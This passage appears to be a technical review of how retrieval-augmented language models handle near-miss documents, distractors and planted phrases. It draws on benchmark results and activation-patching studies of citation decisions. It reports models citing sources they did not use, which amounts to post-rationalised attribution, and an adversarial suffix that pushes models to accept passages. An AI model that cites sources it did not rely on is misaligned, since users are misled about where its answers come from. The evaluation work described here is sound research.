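Some errors occurred because the models did not notice the mismatch. On a subset of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues separately asked the models whether each inapplicable passage applied to the question. The models correctly rejected only 62.4% of the passages, although every passage stated its date, place or entity explicitly. When a model had to answer from a passage it had rejected in this separate task, it still chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time. A model that can explain that Voss only opened the bridge may therefore still fail to use that distinction when answering.

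Telling the models to use only applicable passages, and otherwise to abstain, roughly halved wrong choices, mainly because the models abstained far more often. It also reduced accuracy, even when the correct passage was present. An evaluator who looked only at wrong answers would have counted this as a clear improvement.

### When the passage names another entity altogether

A strict matcher abstains if the passage does not mention the question's entity, but language models sometimes answer anyway. In one control for *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) paired a question about one entity with a passage that made a false claim about another. In the published example, Google's Gemma 2 9B was asked who develops Microsoft SQL Server and answered "Intel", the company named in the passage.

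When the passage did not concern the question's entity, Llama 3.1 8B still gave the passage's answer in 68.0% of cases, Mistral 7B in 36.0% and Gemma in 34.1%. When it did, the rates were 90.3%, 73.6% and 59.4%. A matching entity therefore made the models more likely to use the passage's answer, but they sometimes used it without a match.

Dinh Ho and colleagues added a 20-token string to each passage, optimised to make the model accept what the passage stated, and tested only items on which the model had not accepted it without the string, so these rates do not apply to ordinary documents. The result does show a kind of error that a near-miss test can fail to detect. Neither the matcher nor the reader would answer "Intel", which looks more like entity type matching, since the question called for a company and the passage supplied one. That is why the document about the Tell Bridge belongs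 in the test, even though it cannot separate the matcher from the reader.

### Distractors that resemble the question

A working system usually retrieves the relevant document along with several others. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested how these extra documents affect nanochat, a small open model, using the highest-ranked BM25 results that did not contain the answer. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the question, so these distractors are likely to look relevant. The model became less accurate as the number of distractors increased, and it did worst when the document with the answer was placed between them.

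More distractors also make the input longer, which could have caused the decline by itself. *UNREAL* (2026) compared distractors that a retrieval system had selected for the question with the same number of random ones, always keeping the relevant text in the input. The retrieved distractors reduced scores more, and the difference grew with the number of distractors. Resemblance to the question therefore mattered, not just length, although a retrieved passage may resemble the question in topic as well as in names.

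In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) compared types of distractor at a fixed length. Distractors in the same format as the relevant sentence reduced accuracy the most across the three models they tested. In a related experiment, they hid a target fact among sentences from a novel and added decoys that stated other values in the same phrasing. GPT-4o's accuracy declined as the text grew.

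Decoys like these repeat the statement's form but change its content, so they are more like "Mara Voss designed the Tell Bridge" than "Mara Voss opened the Orrin Bridge". The failures therefore suggest confusion over wording in general, of which a repeated name is only one part.

Ghaffari and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why such errors become more common with more distractors. They assume that the model gives each item in the context a score, that the relevant item's score has an upper limit, and that the distractors' scores vary randomly and independently. The result then depends on the highest-scoring distractor rather than the average one. If each distractor has a 1% chance of scoring high enough to draw attention away from the evidence, the chance that none of N distractors does is 0.99^N, or about 90% for ten distractors and 37% for a hundred.

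To keep accuracy steady, the relevant item's advantage has to grow roughly in proportion to √(log N). This growth is slow, but any fixed advantage eventually becomes too small as N increases. The calculation covers a single step of selecting evidence, and real models have many attention heads and layers, so Ghaffari and colleagues present it as a stress test and not as an account of every error. It does explain why a model can pass the five-document test one document at a time and still fail when given fifty similar documents at once.

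### Evidence that shares no words with the question

The opposite approach is to remove the matching words and see whether the model can still answer. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) does this with a "needle in a haystack" test, which hides one relevant sentence in a long irrelevant text. The question in most such tests repeats words from the hidden sentence, but in NoLiMa it repeats almost none. For example, if the hidden sentence is that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, the question might be which character has been to Dresden. To answer it, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

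The matcher would score zero, since "Dresden" never appears. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts, so it did not need a repeated name to connect a question with its evidence. Its score was 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. A model may therefore be able to connect a question with its evidence without matching names when there is little text to search, but depend on matching to find one sentence among thousands.

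Longer texts are harder for several reasons, so the decline alone does not establish that dependence. Modarressi and colleagues therefore also varied the wording. Models did better when the question repeated words from the evidence, and worse when an irrelevant sentence contained the question's keyword. That irrelevant sentence is the closest thing in NoLiMa to a near-miss document, because it contains the right name but does not help answer the question.

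Small models still found the test difficult in 2026. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives the following accuracy figures for two open models on NoLiMa and on a more conventional question answering task:

| Model and task | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, conventional task | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
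| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, conventional task | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

The two tasks differ in more than shared words, because NoLiMa also requires outside knowledge. But lack of knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because the same questions became harder as the text grew. The paper's own method, which adjusts how the model represents word positions according to the question, also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at 4K from 36.7% to 56.5% without adding any knowledge about opera houses. On some questions, the model must therefore have already known enough but failed to use the right sentence.

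None of these figures covers the largest models of 2026, which may fail in different ways or at different rates.

NoLiMa scores only the answer. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts it so that the model must also cite the sentence that supports the answer, in texts of 10,000 to 1 million characters. It also adds a version with a second planted sentence that contradicts common knowledge. Requiring a citation is useful because a model could name the right character by luck but is less likely to also pick the right sentence.

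A correct answer on NoLiMa without shared words rules out name matching on that question, but it doesn't show what the model does when a matching name is available. A model might use the document's content when it has no alternative and still rely on name matching when the document names the Orrin Bridge. An evaluator who wants to know how a model handles ordinary documents therefore needs near-miss documents.

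### Building a near-miss test

An evaluator can write useful near-miss documents without specialised tools, since the test requires only the model's answers. The main difficulty is minimising the possible explanations for each wrong answer.

Invented names are the simplest way to keep a model from answering from memory. If no Orrin Bridge exists, the model cannot have learned who designed it. The evaluator should still ask each question without a document first and discard any that the model answers correctly, because an invented name may turn out to be real or may suggest an answer. Each name should also appear in different roles across the documents. If Mara Voss designed the bridge in half the documents and opened it in the other half, the evaluator can distinguish a preference for her name from reading or matching.

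Wang and colleagues instead used real facts that the models could already state without a document. This measures how often a near miss can displace a correct answer, but a correct answer does not show that the model used the document. Invented facts make it easier to judge whether answers are grounded.

Each document should differ from a partner in one respect only. "Mara Voss designed the Orrin Bridge" and "Mara Voss opened the Orrin Bridge" differ by one verb, so a model that answers the first and abstains on the second must have used that verb. For sentences with two people, the evaluator can swap the verbs:

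| Document | Matcher | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Mara Voss designed the Orrin Bridge, which Ilan Reck opened. | Mara Voss | Mara Voss |
| Mara Voss opened the Orrin Bridge, which Ilan Reck designed. | Mara Voss | Ilan Reck |

Both sentences contain the same names in the same order, and a program that took the nearest name would return Reck for both. Only a program that used the verbs could get both right. Giving credit only when the model gets both members of a pair right prevents a nearest-name program from scoring on half the test. It also prevents a model from doing well by always abstaining.

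The relations should vary as well. A set that uses only "designed" and "opened" might measure how well a model has learned those two words, as the comparison questions did for the BERT models. The set should count "drew up the plans for" and "was the architect of" as designing the bridge, but not "paid for", "repainted" or "wrote a book about".

The model must be able to abstain without penalty, and the prompt should say so. Otherwise, an answer such as "Mara Voss" may be a forced guess. The evaluator should report the shares of correct, misled and abstaining replies separately, for both answerable and unanswerable documents. Trying more than one wording of the instruction is also worthwhile, because a stricter wording substantially changed the balance between errors and abstentions in *MisleadQA*.

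The test's precision depends on how many unrelated items it includes. If a model is misled on 30 of 100 unrelated near misses, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points. Ten versions of the Orrin Bridge item do not count as ten unrelated items, because they may all share the same peculiarities.

People should check the finished set, even if a program or another model wrote it. Wang and colleagues had two language models screen every item, and a person then removed 64 of the 266 items they flagged. Human annotators later reviewed 150 of the remaining items, and both annotators assigned to each item approved all but one. Lee, Ye and Choi examined 100 of their generated items by hand. In 2% of them, documents covered more than one of the same-named entities, and in 4% the reference answer was wrong. Small error rates matter in a near-miss test because a faulty item can make a careful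 model look as if it is only matching entities.

Document (d) in the opening table has a fault of this kind. It reads "The Orrin Bridge stands by a mill. Ilan Reck designed it." Here "it" could refer to the bridge or the mill, so a cautious reader could reasonably abstain. Changing the first sentence to "The Orrin Bridge opened in spring" removes the doubt and still tests the pronoun.

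## Planting a cited phrase in an unrelated document

Near-miss documents test how a model chooses its answer, but a model may match names only when choosing which document to cite, as in the night-life example. Wallat and colleagues tested for this by planting phrases from a model's answers in irrelevant documents and checking whether the model began to cite them. They reasoned that if a faithful model's answer stays the same, adding an irrelevant document should not change its citations.

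### How the test works

The model was Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters and was trained by Cohere to give cited answers. The questions came from a set of 1,444 in Natural Questions. For each question, the retrieval system picked 30 Wikipedia passages with BM25, re-ranked them with a second model and passed the best five to Command R+. Command R+ then predicted which passages were relevant and which to cite, and wrote the answer twice, first without citations and then with them.

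The test has four steps:

1. Record a cited answer. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2.
2. Take a phrase that carries a citation. The median length was four tokens, so most phrases were a name or a short description and not a complete statement.
3. Append the phrase to a document that does not state the claim. In this case it was a page on Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, which now broke off with the words "at a time when that Carl Weathers".
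4. Ask the question again with the altered document among the passages, and see whether the model cites it for the same phrase.

The model again answered "Carl Weathers", but now cited passages 1 and 2 and the State of the Union page.

Wallat and colleagues planted phrases in three kinds of document: random ones retrieved for other questions, ones the model had predicted to be relevant but had not cited, and ones it had cited for a different statement in the same answer. They discarded runs in which the original phrase did not appear again, because they had no matching citation to compare.

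| Document that received the phrase | Runs | Phrase recurred | Model cited the document for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages are shares of the runs in which the phrase recurred. As a share of all 702 runs, the 57% would be 39%.

### What the 57% measures

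Wallat and colleagues report in their abstract that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". The 57% is how often the model cited a planted document when every run contained one, and it comes from the most effective of the three kinds of planted document. It doesn't show that more than half of a system's ordinary citations are unfaithful, though a reader could easily take it that way. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) likewise note in *Cited but Unused* that the upper figure comes from a condition designed to provoke the behaviour, not to estimate how common it is.

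An estimate for ordinary use would also need to account for how often retrieved passages contain a phrase from the answer without supporting it, which the experiment did not measure. If one answer in ten came with such a passage, and the model cited it 57% of the time, about 6% of answers would have a bad citation of this kind.

An extra citation is also weak evidence about the original ones. In the *Rocky* example, the model kept passages 1 and 2 and added the State of the Union page. It may have read the actor's name in passage 1, then cited every passage that contained it. Command R+ cited three documents per statement on average, so an extra citation was not unusual. If so, the original citation of passage 1 was faithful, and the only bad citation was the one the researchers induced.

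The test shows that a few shared words can be enough for a model to cite a page. This fits van Dort and Heuss's suggestion that a process partly separate from the one that produces a model's answer may determine whether it cites a source. But the test doesn't establish that the answer came from memory, which is part of what post-rationalisation means. A model could cite the State of the Union page whether it got Carl Weathers's name from memory or from passage 1.

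When the planted document does not support the claim, citing it is also incorrect, so a careful reader could catch the error. A model that picks sources by shared phrases may well do so even when the source happens to be right, which a reader could not see. But the test does not measure how often this happens, and a model that ignored every planted phrase could still be answering from memory and choosing its citations carefully afterwards.

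### Whether the planted documents support the claim

Adding "Carl Weathers" to a speech by Nixon doesn't make the speech evidence about *Rocky*. But a passage about Apollo Creed might read like part of a cast list once the name is added. If the altered passage supports the claim, citing it is no longer a mistake.

The experiment first appeared in a preprint by Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, with the same rates but no check for this problem. For the published version, Wallat and colleagues took the runs in which the model had cited a planted document and asked the questions again, supplying different documents each time. They counted how often the original phrase came back:

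| Document that received the phrase | Runs checked | With all originally cited documents | With one originally cited document | With the planted document alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 116 | 35 | 35 | 18 |
| Relevant but uncited | 273 | 111 | 100 | 57 |
| Cited for another statement | 290 | 115 | 93 | 40 |

Wallat and colleagues expected that the model would almost never recover the phrase from the planted document alone, but it did so in 14 to 21% of cases. With all the originally cited documents, it recovered the phrase in only 30 to 41%. They suggest that in the first case the model may have answered from memory, that the planted phrase may have served as a hint, or that a few altered documents did contain the claim. They conclude from the difference between the two rates that most of the altered documents did not contain it.

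That conclusion is probably right, but the check is weak. It measures whether the model repeats a phrase, not whether a document supports a claim, and the model repeated the phrase less than half the time even with the original documents. When the phrase was planted in a relevant but uncited document, the model repeated it about half as often as it did with the full set of originals. If, as an extreme case, a document could lead the model to repeat the phrase only by supporting the claim, about half of those planted documents would have been as good as the originals, and the 57% would fall to roughly 28%. The real correction is probably smaller, since the model could sometimes have recalled "Carl Weathers" whatever document it had. Asking the same questions with no documents would have shown how often.

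### A repetition on smaller models

Khan and Bhuyan appear to have published the only direct replication so far. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and three search agents that other researchers had trained from it. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a leading 2026 model.

Khan and Bhuyan's prompt allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could not cite the planted document alongside the original one. On the earlier question about the Joker, the model first cited the article on Heath Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of the summary of the Batman television episode. The model gave essentially the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

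This is stronger evidence than an extra citation, because the model replaced a source that supported its answer with one that merely repeated some of the words. It still doesn't show where the answer came from. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading, in which the model was following the instruction to answer from the passages and cited one that now contained words from its answer.

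They also added a control that the original experiment lacked, which was to run the same set of passages without the planted phrase. The effect of planting is then

effect = P(cites the document | phrase planted) − P(cites the document | phrase absent)

Removing the phrase from an uncited passage already in the context restores the original input, so the second term is zero if the model always gives the same output for the same input. A random passage needs a separate run without the phrase, because the model might cite it anyway. This happened in only 17 of 7,625 runs across all four models, so the planted words caused almost all the citations of random passages.

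The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model had cited all of these passages without the planted phrase and cited them 79 to 90% of the time with it, so planting lowered the rate. If any citation of such a passage counts, that 79 to 90% can be mistaken for planting's success rate. Wallat and colleagues avoided this mistake by counting only citations attached to the chosen phrase. When Khan and Bhuyan counted in a similarly strict way, the rate was 11 to 20%.

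Training the agents to find correct answers did not noticeably improve their citations. On Natural Questions, they cited the planted on-topic passage for 12.8 to 14.7% of claims, compared with 14.0% for the original model. One agent did slightly worse than the original on another dataset. The study was too small to reliably detect changes smaller than about seven percentage points.

### The effect of topic

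In the original experiment, after the phrase was planted, the model cited relevant documents 57% of the time and random ones 12% of the time. The simplest reading is that a shared phrase has more effect on citation when the document is already on topic. Entity matching would produce this pattern. A page on the State of the Union contains "Carl Weathers" only because someone put it there, but a relevant passage probably also names Apollo Creed or *Rocky*. A model that looked for names from both the question and the answer would cite the relevant passage more often, even if nothing in the passage connected those names.

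However, the two conditions differed in more than topic. Only the relevant documents had passed the model's own relevance check. Wallat and colleagues also added each random document as a sixth passage, but put each altered relevant document back in its original place. Position may matter, since Command R+ cited the first passage more than twice as often as the fifth, although the earlier passages were also ranked as more relevant. Some of the relevant documents may also have supported the claim once altered.

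Khan and Bhuyan made a closer comparison. They put the random passage in place of an existing one, used the same claims in both conditions and did not ask the model to predict relevance first. These are the results for the original Qwen model:

| Dataset | Cited planted on-topic passage | Cited planted random passage |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 (14.0%) | 40 of 371 (10.8%) |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 (9.1%) | 14 of 319 (4.4%) |
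| HAGRID | 64 of 433 (14.8%) | 37 of 433 (8.5%) |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 (2.9%) | 19 of 864 (2.2%) |

The on-topic passages received 1.3 to 2.1 times as many citations as the random ones, compared with almost five times in the original experiment. When the three agents are included, the on-topic rate was higher in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Topic therefore probably matters, but much of the original gap may have come from the set-up or the model.

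The lower overall rates are harder to interpret, because Khan and Bhuyan changed the model, the citation rule and the method of choosing phrases, and kept runs in which the phrase did not recur. With the same model and prompt, rates were also much lower on RAGTruth, which uses web pages instead of Wikipedia, than on the other datasets. A model's planting rate on one kind of document may not hold for another.

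### Other measurements of bad citations

Two other studies give rates that are easy to confuse with the planting results. Abbas and colleagues used substitution, replacing a number or date throughout the retrieved passages. Six open models repeated the original value in 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers the researchers could classify. For the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those answers still included a citation, although the value was no longer in any of the passages. This is better evidence than planting can provide that models add citations to remembered answers, but it only covers cases where the document and the model's memory conflict.

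Their rates also depended on how they made the edit. With Qwen2.5-7B, moving a date by two to five years gave a rate of 4.6%, and moving it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%, probably because the model was more likely to reject an implausible date. An earlier version of the procedure left the original value in passage titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested newer models without planting anything in *Retrieved but Not Read*. They asked about facts that had changed since the models were trained, such as which club a footballer plays for, and measured how often a model's answer cited a page that contradicted it. When every model had the same search results, the rate ranged from 1.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B.

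On questions that included a request for a source, 27 of 33 citations for outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. These figures are closer to what users would encounter, but they leave out citations to pages that agree with a remembered answer, so a low rate of contradiction doesn't rule out post-rationalisation.

### Running the test on another system

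An evaluator needs to be able to edit the passages that reach the model and run the same question repeatedly. The passages should otherwise stay fixed, because a new search could change the citations by itself. The most important control is the same set of passages without the planted phrase. Many hosted models' outputs vary from run to run, so the evaluator should measure how often this happens, even with on-topic passages.

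Three further versions of the document make the result easier to interpret. Suppose the model has answered "Mara Voss" and cited a document that says she designed the Orrin Bridge. The evaluator takes another document about the bridge, one that doesn't mention its designer, and adds one of the following:

| Text added | What a citation of this document for the answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The model sometimes cites it anyway |
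| "Ilan Reck" | The model reacts to any added name |
| "Mara Voss" | The model cites a document for containing its answer |
| "Mara Voss opened the Orrin Bridge." | The model matches both names but ignores the relation |
| "Mara Voss designed the Orrin Bridge." | The citation is correct |

The last version measures how often the model cites an additional source that does support the answer. If it rarely does, a low rate for "Mara Voss" alone may only mean that the model tends to cite only the source it already has. If the model cites the "opened" and "designed" versions equally often, it is probably choosing sources by name. The "opened" version is a near-miss document that tests the citation instead of the answer.

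The evaluator should vary the position of the added text, since both published experiments put it at the end of the passage. For each version, the evaluator should record whether the model added the new citation to its original one or replaced the original. The evaluator should also report how many runs changed the answer, so that readers can calculate the rate with or without those runs.

A few hundred claims are enough for a rough estimate. Khan and Bhuyan's 14.0% on Natural Questions came from 371 claims and had a 95% confidence interval of 10.4 to 17.8%. As with near-miss items, claims that share passages add less information than unrelated ones.

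## How one model decides to attach a citation

The planting experiments changed the documents and recorded which ones the model cited. Van Dort and Heuss instead looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the parts that determine whether an answer gets a citation at all. They conclude that the decision relies heavily on entity matching. Their evidence that the repeated name matters is good, but they compared only two kinds of document, and a model that only matches names would behave the same way on both as a model that reads the text.

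### Two runs of the same question

The questions came from PopQA, a dataset of short questions about single facts. Van Dort and Heuss ran each question twice with the same instructions but a different document. In one run, the document was a sentence that stated the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In the other, it was a distractor, a factual sentence that stated the same type of relation about something else. The names in both sentences took up the same number of tokens. For the Uganda question, the distractor would have been something like "Lima is the capital of Peru."

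The prompt already contained the start of the reply, "The capital of Uganda is", so the model only had to supply "Kampala" and whatever followed. An opening bracket after "Kampala" would start a citation, while a full stop would end the sentence without one. The prompt contained only one document, so the model had to decide whether to cite but not which source to cite.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely. Van Dort and Heuss subtracted the logit of the full stop from the logit of the bracket. A positive difference means the bracket, which starts a citation, is more likely than the full stop. At a difference of 4, the bracket is about 55 times as likely as the full stop, and at −2, the full stop is about 7 times as likely as the bracket.

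The analysis covered only examples that shared one sentence template and in which the model clearly preferred both to cite the supporting document and to stop after the distractor. This reduces noise but leaves out the questions on which the model wavered, where a weakness in how it decides might be easiest to see.

### Activation patching

Activation patching means copying an internal value from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. The run with the supporting document is the clean run, and the run with the distractor is the corrupted run. A single test has four steps:

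1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one value with the one saved from the clean run.
4. See how far the logit difference has moved towards its level in the clean run.

The researchers then repeat this for other parts of the model. Van Dort and Heuss patched the output of attention heads, the output of MLP layers, and the residual stream, which is the full list of numbers that the model keeps for a token at a given layer. They expressed each result as a score:

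Score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after the patch. The score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch restored half the gap. A patch with no effect scores 0, and one that fully restores the preference for citing scores 1.

In this example, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a patched difference of 1, which makes the bracket 2.7 times as likely as the full stop, rather than equally likely. A patch that scored 0.3 would leave the difference at −0.2, and the full stop would still be slightly more likely than the bracket.

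The choice of measure and documents follows the usual advice. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared several versions of the method and recommended measuring logit differences rather than probabilities. They also recommended replacing key words with similar ones rather than adding random noise to them, because noise can disrupt a model in ways that ordinary text does not.

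Patching can be done in two directions. Denoising copies clean values into the corrupted run to test whether a value is enough to restore the citation. Noising copies corrupted values into the clean run to test whether the value is necessary for the citation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that these tests address different questions and can give different results.

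Suppose that a model cites only when two internal signals, A and B, are both present, and that the distractor produces neither. Restoring A alone does not bring the citation back, because B is still missing, but removing either signal from the clean run stops the citation. If either signal alone were enough, restoring one would bring the citation back, and removing one from the clean run would make no difference, because the other would remain.

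The citation results resembled the case in which the model needs both components. Noising at many places in the model reduced its preference for citing, while denoising a single component rarely restored that preference in full. Van Dort and Heuss found no single head that controls whether the model cites. They therefore describe an "attributional ensemble", a large group of attention heads and MLP layers that is easy to disrupt but hard to activate.

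### From the repeated name to the bracket

The earliest effect appeared where the document names the question's entity, at "Uganda" in "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." Restoring the output of the first MLP layer (layer 0) at that token moved the model back towards citing. Van Dort and Heuss interpret this as "entity enrichment", in which the layer adds information about the entity to the token's internal value.

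The effect at layer 0 may have a simpler explanation. At that layer a token has taken in little information from the words around it, so its value mostly reflects the word itself. Copying that value into the corrupted run is therefore much like replacing "Peru" with "Uganda" in the distractor. If so, the patch confirms that the name matters but shows little about what layer 0 contributes to citing. Zhang and Nanda note that in GPT-2, an older model from OpenAI, the first MLP layer has a large influence on the output whatever the task. Llama may differ, but a strong effect at layer 0 is weak evidence for a step specialised for citing.

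The more striking effect appeared at the second mention of the entity, in the question "What is the capital of Uganda?" Although the question has the same wording in both runs, copying the internal value at "Uganda" from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation.

This is possible because a token's internal value also depends on the text before it. The question's "Uganda" starts with the same value in both runs, and attention heads at each layer can then add information from earlier words, including those in the document. The document is the only earlier text that differs between the runs, so any difference between the two values must have come from it. A head can find an earlier "Uganda" to match only in the clean run.

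Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the value carries an internal flag marking the entity as one that the document also mentions. Researchers have found similar components before. Zhang and Nanda describe a head in GPT-2 small that, when a name appears a second time, attends to the first appearance and signals the repetition. This helps the model complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. A signal for a repeated name can therefore be used in quite different tasks, so finding one does not show how the model uses it.

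The value could also contain more than the flag. "Uganda" follows "Kampala is the capital of" in the document and "What is the capital of" in the question, so by the middle layers the value at either "Uganda" could reflect the relation as well as the name. It could even include the answer, if a head had already copied "Kampala" from the document.

After that, the signal passes through a dense band of attention heads and MLP layers between layers 10 and 20. Some individual heads there appeared critical, such as L15H8 (head 8 in layer 15). Replacing such a head's output with its output from the corrupted run removed more than 60% of the effect. With the invented numbers above, that would reduce the logit difference from 4 to below 0.4, where the model is about as likely to cite as not. Restoring a single head's clean output in the corrupted run typically recovered only 10 to 30% of the effect.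 The logit difference would then be between −1.4 and −0.2, so the model would still not cite.

Van Dort and Heuss propose that these middle layers carry out several checks that must all succeed, but they did not establish what the checks are. This matters for their conclusion because one of the checks could be whether the document states the right relation.

The last stage is at the end of the answer, where MLP layers such as layer 16 and heads such as L24H13 raise the logit of the bracket relative to the full stop. Van Dort and Heuss acknowledge that the score cannot show whether a component encourages the model to cite or only discourages it from ending the sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a worse case. The full stop has a high logit in the corrupted run, so a patch that only damages the model may lower that logit and appear to promote citation. They advise checking the values for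 the two tokens separately.

### The role of the answer

Van Dort and Heuss found that the internal value at the answer, "Kampala", was not one of the decisive sites for the citation. They had expected it to be among the most important, as one would expect if the citation depended on the model having used the document to produce its answer. They take the result to suggest that citing may be a separate process that runs alongside answering. If so, a model could answer from memory while a name match produced the citation, and it would look as if the model had consulted the document.

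That possibility is worth taking seriously and fits what the planting tests found, but the patching result supports it less than it first appears to. The model chooses between the bracket and the full stop at the last token of the answer, so whatever influences the choice has to reach that position by the final layer. Van Dort and Heuss report a cluster of effects there, so their negative finding must concern how the model represents the answer, not the position as a whole. The two are hard to separate when they share a token.

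The answer may also have been the same in both runs. PopQA's questions cover facts that a model may have learned in training, and Llama probably learned that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. If it gave that answer with both the distractor and the supporting document, copying the representation of "Kampala" from one run to the other would change little, even if the decision to cite always depended on the answer. The paper doesn't separate out the questions that the model could answer from memory. Doing so would help, because on the remaining questions the two runs would usually have different answers, and an influence of the answer on the citation could show up.

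Patching can also miss components that matter. Zhang and Nanda tested it on a task in GPT-2 small for which earlier researchers had already mapped the responsible heads. They patched one head at a time using the method they recommend, which replaces words and measures logit differences. They detected only one of the three heads that copy the correct name to the output, and neither of the two main heads that signal a repeated name. One known cause is that models have backup components, which take over when researchers disrupt the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups compensate for about 70% of the lost contribution, so only 30% of a component's real effect would be visible.

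### Turning citations up and down

After finding the components, van Dort and Heuss tested whether they could control citation by multiplying the components' outputs by a constant. They first tried to correct missed and spurious citations on PopQA.

For missed citations, they took every component that scored above 0.10 in the denoising tests and multiplied its output by 1.2. This restored more than 90% of the citations and had almost no effect on the answers. Using only the components that scored above 0.20 required stronger amplification to come close to the same result. For spurious citations, they took the components that had mattered most in the noising tests and multiplied their outputs by 0.6. This removed 9 of 13 spurious citations but made the answers slightly less accurate. With only 13 cases, the true removal rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 87%.

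Changing the components changed what the model wrote, which is good evidence that they influence citation but doesn't show that they distinguish good citations from bad ones. When van Dort and Heuss applied one setting across the whole PopQA set, strengthening the components produced more correct citations with supporting documents but also slightly more spurious ones with distractors. Weakening them reduced both. The best compromise, a multiplier of 1.1, gave a small improvement. The components therefore seem to have mostly affected how readily the model cited in general, rather than whether it cited the right documents.

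The same components had some effect on HotpotQA, a harder task whose questions require facts from more than one document. Van Dort and Heuss ran 6,808 of these questions without adjusting which components they used. They counted a citation as strictly correct only if the model cited every document it needed and no others.

| HotpotQA result | Unmodified model | Components amplified |
|---|---|---|
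| Citations strictly correct | 0.1% | 2.4% (×1.2) |
| Answer and citations both correct | 4 of 6,808 | 124 of 6,808 (×1.3) |
| Answer correct | 55% | 64% |

The paper describes the first two changes as more than 20-fold and 31-fold improvements. This is accurate but flattering, because even after amplification fewer than one answer in forty had strictly correct citations. The count excludes near misses in format, such as "from Document 1", so the true rates are probably somewhat higher.

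A model that almost never cites in the required format has few correct citations to lose by citing more. If amplification only made brackets more common, some of the new citations would still be correct, and the number of partly correct ones also rose. Adding a constant to the bracket's logit would be a useful control, because it makes the model cite more often without changing any internal component. If that produced the same gain, the HotpotQA result would be little evidence that the components help the model choose its sources. The paper reports no such control, but it does report that over-citation stayed limited, which counts somewhat against the simplest version of the explanation that the model just cites more often.

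The rise in correct answers is harder to explain if the two processes are separate. If the components affected only citation, amplifying them should not have raised accuracy by nine percentage points. The components may also help the model use the documents. Or amplification may have led to longer replies, which had more chances to contain the expected words. Van Dort and Heuss did not test which explanation is right.

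### What the two documents cannot separate

The main objection is that the distractors don't separate naming the entity from supporting the answer. This objection is not in the paper, but it follows from the design. "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" names the question's entity and supports the answer, while "Lima is the capital of Peru" does neither. Documents (a) and (b) in the five-document table, about the Orrin Bridge and the Tell Bridge, differ in the same way, and the matcher and the reader gave identical results on them.

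Suppose one model cites any document that mentions Uganda, and another cites only a document that states Uganda's capital. Both would cite the supporting document and not the distractor, so both would qualify for the analysis, and their citations would look the same throughout.

Patching doesn't solve this, because it can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that deal with Merkel or Biden, but misses any that deal with political leaders in general, because those do the same thing in both runs.

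Van Dort and Heuss deliberately kept the type of relation the same in both documents. A component that detected only the words "is the capital of" would have much the same value in both runs, so patching it would have no effect. A component that detected a repeated "Uganda" would have different values in the two runs, as would one that detected a statement of Uganda's capital, so patching would pick out both without distinguishing them. The experiment could therefore provide evidence that the model matched names, but not that it did nothing more.

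Some of the results suggest that the model does more than match names. If a repeated name were enough to trigger a citation, restoring the name's internal value at an early layer should have restored most of the preference for citing, but patching one component rarely did. This may be because the patch left traces of the distractor's own name in place, or because the model also requires the document to state the right relation.

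It would also arise if the model required a second name. The supporting document contains both "Kampala" and "Uganda", and the distractor contains neither, so a model that looked for both names could tell the documents apart without reading anything about capitals. Document (b) still contains the answer's name, since it describes Mara Voss as the designer of the Tell Bridge. The study's distractors therefore differ from the supporting documents more than (b) differs from (a).

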